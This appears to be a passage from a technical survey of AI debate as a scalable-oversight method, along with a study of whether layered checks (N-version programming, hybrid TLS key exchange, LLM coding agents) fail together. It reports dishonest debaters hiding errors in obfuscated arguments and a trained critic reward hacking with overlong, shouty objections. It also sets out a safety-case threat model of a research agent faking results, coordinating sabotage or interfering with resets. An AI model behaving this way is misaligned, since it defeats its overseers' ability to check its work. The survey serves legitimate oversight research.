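The five-step game had gained at least seven rules. Some were meant to fix problems that earlier rules had caused or made worse. For example, debaters could return to the same question forever only because the new format let them choose the next topic. Human players also needed extra arrangements. A person can't be copied, so a teammate who hadn't seen the later rounds might answer the cross-examination instead.

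The 2018 theorem didn't rule out any of these failures, because it is about an exact algorithm judging exact statements, in which no phrase can change its meaning. The 2005 proof for WPA2 was similarly correct but didn't cover packet numbers. Irving and colleagues, however, had said that their theorem might not carry over to people. The trials were informative because half the debaters were trying to deceive the judge.

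### A thousand steps and one mistake

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help either. In the prime-counting game Bob always knew which half was wrong, but here the honest debater has to guess at each split, and the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

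An honest debater can say that a 1,000-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of that length, and the judge can hardly tell the two situations apart. Suppose the judge thinks each equally likely, checks 100 random steps and finds no mistake. A sound argument always passes this check, and an argument with one flawed step passes 90% of the time, so the judge should be only about 53% confident that the argument is sound.

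Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that simple tests show to be composite. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number. They don't think this example would fool a judge, because it is obvious that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by their physics trials, where they could construct such arguments for every question they studied. An expert might sense that an argument was needlessly messy, but that sense comes from experience, which is hard to convey in a debate.

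The problem is much smaller when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, then checking 50 steps at random will expose a failed argument more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either this robust or short enough to check in full.

In AI debate, the harmful complexity is in the argument, not the rules. IPsec's designers added most of its options to satisfy different users, but a dishonest debater can make an argument long on purpose. Economy of mechanism in the rules would not prevent this.

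### Doubly-efficient debate

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only what those debaters could verify themselves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that debate can still save a great deal of human effort within that limit. Both the judge and the honest debater work in limited time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time. The simplest version works as follows:

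1. A writes out every step of an argument, predicting what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgment.
2. B names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows like T log T, while the number of questions put to people stays the same. In the example above, the honest debater would examine all 1,000 steps and name the false one, and a person would check it. This relies on the theorem's assumption that debaters can predict human judgment accurately at every step. An argument with a mistake that neither debater can find violates that assumption.

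Cross-examination lets the judge read only the disputed part of A's argument. Without it, the judge's work also grows with the amount of memory the computation needs. Cross-examination is easy with language models because researchers can rerun the same model without the later messages.

Cross-examination also helps when people disagree. In this version, A predicts the probability of each answer and the protocol draws one at random. If A could choose the outcomes, each might look plausible while the final result was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2018. To prevent this, each debater gets a random number from a copy of the other, and the two numbers determine the outcome, so neither controls it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. A predicts that 75% of people would find a certain study clearly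 flawed, and B disputes this. A wins if the share of human raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version also requires that small errors have limited effects. If no human probability changes by more than d, the final probability may change by at most K × d, for some number K. The number of human judgments grows in proportion to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgments for a single disputed step. The protocol guarantees that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes this more reliable.

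| Protocol | Honest debater's computing power | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 game | Unlimited | Any problem in PSPACE |
| 2018 game with cross-examination | Unlimited | Any problem in NEXP |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial | Problems whose full argument a person could check in a polynomial number of steps |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the proof checker Lean to check their main theorem, which covers uncertain human judgments. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness but not its memory use, and that it measures time only by counting questions to the human or other outside source. The proof also takes random numbers from an external source instead of the debaters' copies, so it doesn't check that use of cross-examination. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving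 (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". A proof checker can't confirm that people judge as the model assumes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some questions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) compares this work to cryptography, which also aims to prove guarantees under clear assumptions that fit real systems. It explains why the 2023 assumptions may not fit. An AI system may solve a problem quickly with learned shortcuts, while an argument that people can follow would be too long to write out. Debaters could break such a problem into parts and expand only the disputed one, but the parts may again contain a wrong answer that neither debater can locate. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, is an attempt to handle this.

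### Experiments with human and model judges

Most experiments on debate have tested something simpler, whether judges choose the right answer more often after reading a debate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a long text that the judge could see only in short quotations. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

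Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, again with a text hidden from the judges. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, but in consultancies, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate still did better than consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters passing on information that the judge lacked. This matters for oversight because a judge may have all the relevant information about an advanced system's work and still not understand it.

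Later experiments with human judges were more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with about half starting from a false belief. Debate clearly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have given 50%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

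Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge could check the critic's reasoning. Their critics were free to agree with a solution. With one pair of Qwen models on programming problems, debate scored 0.83 and consultancy 0.69 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Debate without rebuttals scored 0.85, so the rebuttals did not improve the score. Judges also tended to follow the critic even when it was wrong.

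These experiments mostly used debaters that nobody had trained to win, although the original proposal was about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) reported the first improvement in judges' accuracy from such training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before starting to fall. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, an extra round of debate compensated, unlike the rebuttals in Elasky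 and colleagues' tests.

The training exposed another way to win dishonestly. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, even against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues responded by limiting objections to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. A critic that has found a subtle mistake may also need more than 150 words to explain it.

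## Debate protocols with stronger guarantees (2025–2026)

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments, but it requires the honest debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Researchers wanted to return to splitting an argument into parts and expanding only one, without letting a dishonest debater hide a mistake among the parts. Two protocols now do this for a limited class of arguments. The second, from October 2026, is simpler and has a stronger guarantee.

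### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false subclaim and only says how likely each one is to be true. Once Bob has also given a probability for Alice's main answer, each round works as follows:

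1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains from Bob in proportion to the difference.
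4. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities. If Bob gives false probabilities, he eventually has to contradict himself or be checked against that judgment. Because the stakes rise steeply from round to round, the resulting loss outweighs his earlier gains.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to find the false one. In this protocol, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities can still imply that the main claim is false, because he can also state that exactly one subclaim is wrong. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a mistake the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point, and she gains very little.

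The proof shows that, for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth on average. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, so nobody could run it. The theorem shows only that a good Bob exists, and training still has to find him. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small.

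Because Bob is free to express doubt, he can defeat a delicate argument from an honest Alice by putting slightly low probabilities on many subclaims. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is stable, for some limit ρ, if shifting the probability of every subclaim by a small amount ε shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. With ρ = 4, errors of one percentage point in the subclaims move the conclusion by at most four points. If a conclusion needs all of 99 subclaims to be true, the same errors can move it by 99 points.

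An honest Alice may fail to win with an unstable argument, but a dishonest Alice can't use the instability to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. They add an important exception for arguments made stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote, which is safe only if the pieces are independent. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so it would count ten studies that use the same faulty data as ten votes.

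The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. When training succeeds, Alice answers all but a small fraction of them correctly, but the wrong answers could all concern the same topic.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later co-wrote the October 2026 protocol found and fixed it, and a corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

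### A simpler protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems without asking Bob for probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone has agreed on must then produce her answer, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses.
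4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that the protocol prescribes, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim.
5. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Li and colleagues' example is a claim in social science that everyone agrees to accept if a majority of the published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of picking one she misreported.

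Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim. A single false report would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if every report is true.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight the sub-claims can have under this condition. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's result is wrong, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

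| Alice's argument | Errors that would overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | At least 25% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are true | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |
| One essential paper and 66 of 99 others support the claim | The essential one, or 17 others | 4.9 | At least 20% |

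In the first row, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17. In the last row, the essential paper has a weight of 1 and each of the other 66 has a weight of 1/17, so Bob checks the essential paper about a fifth of the time.

If Alice's main answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of moving from one false statement to another, where ρ is the sensitivity. Over d levels, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false statement that a person can judge. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³ = 970,299 final sub-claims.

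With a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, a liar may win most of them. But an honest Alice never loses if her argument is sufficiently robust and she can answer every sub-claim, so a single loss exposes a lie. Running 191 debates exposes a liar with a probability of at least 95%. That is about three times 64, but a tiny fraction of 970,299.

The two protocols compare as follows:

| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
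|---|---|---|
| Bob's job | Estimate the probability of every subclaim | Check the sensitivity, then choose at random |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Each question |
| Bob's winning strategy | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same whatever Alice does |

The third row shows the difference between an average-case and a worst-case guarantee. The last row covers two kinds of equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. In training, Bob would have to keep adapting as Alice changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her. In the October protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a player's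 best choice whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The newer protocol has fewer rules and stronger proven guarantees, which fits the advice to keep designs simple. But besides deleting rules, its designers also had to recognise that stability was the same thing as fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had already studied. They could then use existing mathematics to work out how Bob should choose. WireGuard's developers had likewise simplified their protocol after a formal analysis.

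Neither protocol can find the one false step in a 1,000-step argument. Both avoid the problem by not rewarding arguments that depend on every step being correct. This seems reasonable when each step needs fuzzy human judgment, but it also excludes ordinary mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might submit the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker such as Lean and debate the rest.

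### How much checking is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed to check Alice. If every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 90% chance of being right, the bound is 0.8 × 64 = 51.2, so at least 52 judgments are needed. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checkers can see the whole argument.

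The count includes judgments that Bob obtains or predicts for himself, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, a person might answer only one question, but Bob would first have to examine all 970,299 final sub-claims.

The bound assumes that the final sub-claims are all different questions and that human judgment is a black box, or oracle, that the protocol can query but not inspect. Proofs about computer programs often avoid the second assumption. One famous theorem is that a single untrusted prover, without an opponent, can convince a limited checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns statements into arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x × y, and then tests the resulting formulas with numbers other than 0 and 1.

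This doesn't work with a human judge, who can say whether a study is flawed but not what the verdict would be if "flawed" had the value 5. In *The need to relativise in debate* (2025), Irving argued that results about AI oversight should therefore still hold when all the parties can consult the same oracle. The 2018 theorem about two competing debaters meets this requirement, but the single-prover proof does not. To beat the lower bound, researchers would have to assume something more specific about how people judge.

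*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is only about how much the judge has to read. It represents a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total, 20 for the pointer and one for each of the three values.

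They use this method to show that for any problem the 2018 game can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, whatever the problem, but that is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input, and harder problems can take more. For example, the method uses 43 bits if the judge's checking procedure needs a circuit with a trillion gates.

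Most of these bits only specify where the judge should look, so they aren't comparable to the 52 human judgments above. The result also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the wrong gate, which he can't do with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or when the protocol has to consult human judgment.

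### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

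The sketch assumes prover-estimator debate, though most of the argument would also apply to other protocols. The theorem is about what the game rewards. Buhl and colleagues list several other things that must hold:

| Condition | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training finds the honest strategies | The debaters avoid trying arguments that would earn high rewards, so training never reinforces them |
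| Human input is good enough | Judges make systematic errors, or a model that imitates them does |
| The relevant arguments are stable | The protocol gives no useful answer to many questions |
| The agent stays honest in use | It behaves differently once training stops, so the company has to keep training it |
| A few errors are harmless | One bad action, or a few coordinated ones, causes serious damage |

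Buhl and colleagues call the first problem exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. A more ordinary risk is that training doesn't reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions and found that they settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies instead of honest ones. Both started from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model whose estimates weren't always valid probabilities even before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the verdicts of stronger models, not to win the game in the theorem. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but one experiment with such a small model is weak evidence about the best current systems. It does show that ordinary training can fail to find an equilibrium that exists.

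The last condition depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% are bad. That averages one bad action per run, which may be harmless if sabotage takes ten. But over 100 runs, the same rate allows 100 bad actions, which could all fall in one run. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training and regular resets to make coordination harder, and they note that the agent might interfere with the resets. For the most dangerous systems, they don't expect even a few errors to be harmless.

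Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, the 2020 rule against using a phrase in two senses, so Buhl and colleagues point out that Alice might define a term differently in different subclaims. The October protocol has no cross-examination either, but its theorem avoids the issue by assuming that the agreed rule combines correct answers to the subclaims into a correct answer to the main claim, and that people can easily verify this.

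Honesty in a debate doesn't guarantee everything a company might care about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) finds that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debate conveys to the judge.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques". The October protocol would improve the part of the argument about what the game rewards and might make training easier, but it doesn't provide the other conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In industries where failures can kill people, a safety case guides how engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that alignment researchers have moved away from this practice and often present safety cases as justifications for systems that developers have already built.

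### When the judge is wrong

Both new protocols define the correct answer to a final sub-claim as whatever the human judge says. Neither models why people make mistakes or which mistakes are likely. A protocol can therefore fail because of the judge's mistakes even though its theorems are true, just as WPA2 failed despite a correct proof.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the usual assumption that a procedure consulting people at every point where their judgment is needed would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full. Running it would take a very large amount of resources, and debate is meant to reach the same answer with far fewer. If the full procedure would reach a wrong answer because people share a false belief, a perfect debate would reach the same wrong answer.

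Random mistakes are the easier kind to handle. If a judge gets 1% of the final sub-claims wrong at random, an honest Alice in the three-level example loses 1% of her debates instead of none. A lying Alice whom Bob catches at the minimum rate of 1 in 64 loses about 2.5%. A single loss no longer proves that Alice lied, but fewer than a thousand debates would usually be enough to tell an honest Alice from a lying one.

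Repetition doesn't help with systematic mistakes. If most judges wrongly accept a certain kind of statistical argument, Alice can build her case on it, and she will win every debate that reaches that point. The expensive procedure would have to avoid the error by asking different questions, which Irving calls "a lot to ask". Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. That only works if someone knows where the biases are, and trial debates may not reveal them in fields where nobody can check the answers.

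## Whether added layers of checking fail together (1986–2026)

Repeating a debate doesn't correct a false belief that most judges share, but adding a different kind of check might, if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the existing checks. Since the 1980s, engineers have studied whether added checks fail together, mostly by having several people each write a version of the same program. In 2026, researchers repeated some of that work with AI systems writing the programs.

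### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful cases. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the cases. More generally, if the checks miss shares p and q, and the correlation between their failures is r, the share that both miss is

pq + r × √(p(1−p) × q(1−q))

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases and r = 0.3, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%, of those cases. The second check still catches 63% of what the first one misses, but the pair lets through almost four times as many harmful cases as independent checks would.

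Checks can fail together without influencing each other, because some cases may be hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee worked out this explanation for software in the 1980s, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI systems that write and test programs. For example, suppose one case in ten is hard, and each check misses about 59% of the hard cases and 4.5% of the others. Each check then misses 10% overall, and the correlation between any two checks' misses is 0.3.

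| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.05% |

Almost everything that gets past two checks is a hard case, so each further check misses about 59% of what reaches it. An adversary who can tell which cases are hard would get past the checks even more often, because these percentages apply only when nobody chooses the cases.

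Layers also add false alarms. Suppose each of two checks independently flags 5% of harmless cases, and either check can block a case. Together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless cases. If 100 cases in 100,000 are harmful, either check alone catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms. If the checks' misses have a correlation of 0.3, adding the second check catches about six more harmful cases and raises about 4,745 more false alarms. Blocking a case only when both checks flag it would cut false alarms to 0.25% of harmless cases, but the pair would then miss 16.3% of harmful cases, compared with 10% for one check.

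### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A majority vote among three checks is a compromise between those two rules. N-version programming applies majority voting to software. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. Early estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every version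 on a million more tests and compared the 241 values it produced per test with those from a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests. Eight versions failed at once on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with far more than the 99% confidence they had required.

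Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had examined appeared in versions from both universities, so studying at different ones didn't protect the programmers. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the common mistakes.

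Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the missile problem may exaggerate how often versions fail together. Its specification often combines conditions with "or", so an error in one condition is hidden when another condition is true. Suppose two versions each make an internal error on 1% of tests, independently, and the other conditions are all false on 10% of tests. Each version then visibly fails on 0.1% of tests. Both visibly fail on 10% × 1% × 1% = 0.001% of tests, ten times the 0.0001% that independence would predict from their visible failure rates. This correlation comes from the structure of the task, since the programmers' errors are unrelated.

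In other experiments, ambiguous or incomplete specifications caused many of the shared faults, and testing left those faults behind. Bishop describes a German experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The programs originally had 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining faults had a common source.

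Failures can also be negatively correlated. In one pair of faults that Bishop studied, one program's errors always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0, and the other's always produced a 0 where it should have been 1, so the two could never be wrong together. Designers who could arrange this deliberately would get fewer joint failures than if the programs failed independently, but here it happened by accident.

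### When dependent versions still beat one

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the 1986 experiment had used students and a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own published experiments. They also pointed out that they had never called the method useless, and had concluded only that failures weren't independent, so predictions based on independence might be too optimistic.

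Their own data show a large benefit from voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average version fails about 698 times in a million tests, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, fails about 37 times. Voting therefore makes failures 19 times rarer, compared with roughly 640 times if the versions had failed independently.

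The size of the benefit is hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues made the same calculation for 20 versions of a NASA program, tested under six combinations of simulated sensor failures. Voting made failures between 2 and 64 times rarer, depending on the combination. As the versions became more reliable, voting tended to help more in the missile data but less in the NASA data. Littlewood and colleagues used this contrast to dispute Les Hatton's 1997 argument that several ordinary versions are more cost-effective than one excellent version. That might be true for a particular system, but they found no general rule for knowing in advance whether it is.

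Keeping versions independent has drawbacks besides the extra programming. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used diverse software in its flight controls, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. A requirements mistake would affect every version, so measures that reduce one kind of shared failure can increase another. Littlewood and colleagues add that diversity should improve even very reliable systems, provided that the extra complexity of the architecture doesn't cancel the gain. Here Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism conflicts with their principle of separation of privilege.

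### Hybrid key exchange

In one part of cryptography, designers can prove that a second layer helps. When a browser connects to a website with TLS 1.3, the two usually agree on a secret using elliptic curves, a well-studied method that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break. ML-KEM is a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, but researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. A hybrid key exchange runs both methods and derives the connection's keys from both secrets:

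key = H(s₁, s₂)

Here s₁ is the elliptic-curve secret, s₂ is the ML-KEM secret, and H is a function that mixes them thoroughly. An attacker who learns only one secret cannot compute the key, so the attacker has to break both methods. The chance of that is at most the chance of breaking the stronger one, however correlated the two are.

The same limit applies to two checks when either can block a case, but the second check adds false alarms. A hybrid's second method uses some data and computing time, but it never rejects an honest connection if both methods work correctly. The proof matters because extra cryptography can do harm, as Dolev and Yao showed in 1983 with their double-wrapped exchange. But the proof has limits, since an attacker may be able to predict both secrets if both methods take their random numbers from the same faulty generator.

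*Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) defines three hybrids, and the IETF published it on its standards track in August 2026. The dispute is about a separate draft that would let TLS use ML-KEM alone. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, Bernstein (2025) argued that the working group's chairs were wrong to declare consensus for adopting it. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), the draft went through three final reviews in the working group and several appeals before the IETF's steering group asked for last comments by 13 August 2026.

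Opponents of the draft say that the second layer has almost no overhead. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, says a hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time, and calls ML-KEM alone worse by every measure. Dukhovni (2026), replying on the same mailing list, points out that the draft would give people who have already chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it, without recommending it or putting it on the standards track. Some purchasing rules require a standalone option.

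Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, formally analysed both options and prefers hybrids until a quantum computer can completely break the elliptic-curve part. After that, that part would add work without adding protection. According to Sardar, a hybrid implementation must validate both parts, tie them to the handshake messages, and stop the connection if something fails. A program using one method would need each of these steps only once or not at all.

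Simplicity could be an argument for either side. A connection that uses ML-KEM alone has one fewer algorithm and no combining step. But the draft lengthens the list of choices by adding three standalone options to a standard that already has three hybrids. Most programs would also still need their elliptic-curve code for hybrids and to connect with older systems. Bernstein's rule for forecasting flaws from lines of code doesn't settle this, because Bernstein exempts hybrids like these. If all the second layer requires is 32 bytes and careful programming, it looks worthwhile for as long as people seriously doubt the first.

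### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI companies increasingly use one language model to check another, and no comparable proof exists for that arrangement. The nearest evidence comes from programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests and went on to the million tests.

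| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one version | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of three, by majority | 37 | 131 |

The agents' failures were again far from independent. Many pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same tests, and many agents made the same geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

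Voting reduced failures by a factor of three for the agents' programs, compared with a factor of 19 for the students'. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is worthwhile. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, though the worst groups still failed 419 times. However, one version that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the average failures for single versions. Outvoting an unusually bad program is useful, but it is easier than correcting a mistake that several good programs share.

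A single programming problem is a narrow basis for conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor nearly impossible. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of instruction. Among solutions that passed some basic tests, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 90% of groups of three and 91% of groups of five. The groups of five achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, this figure fell to 24%.

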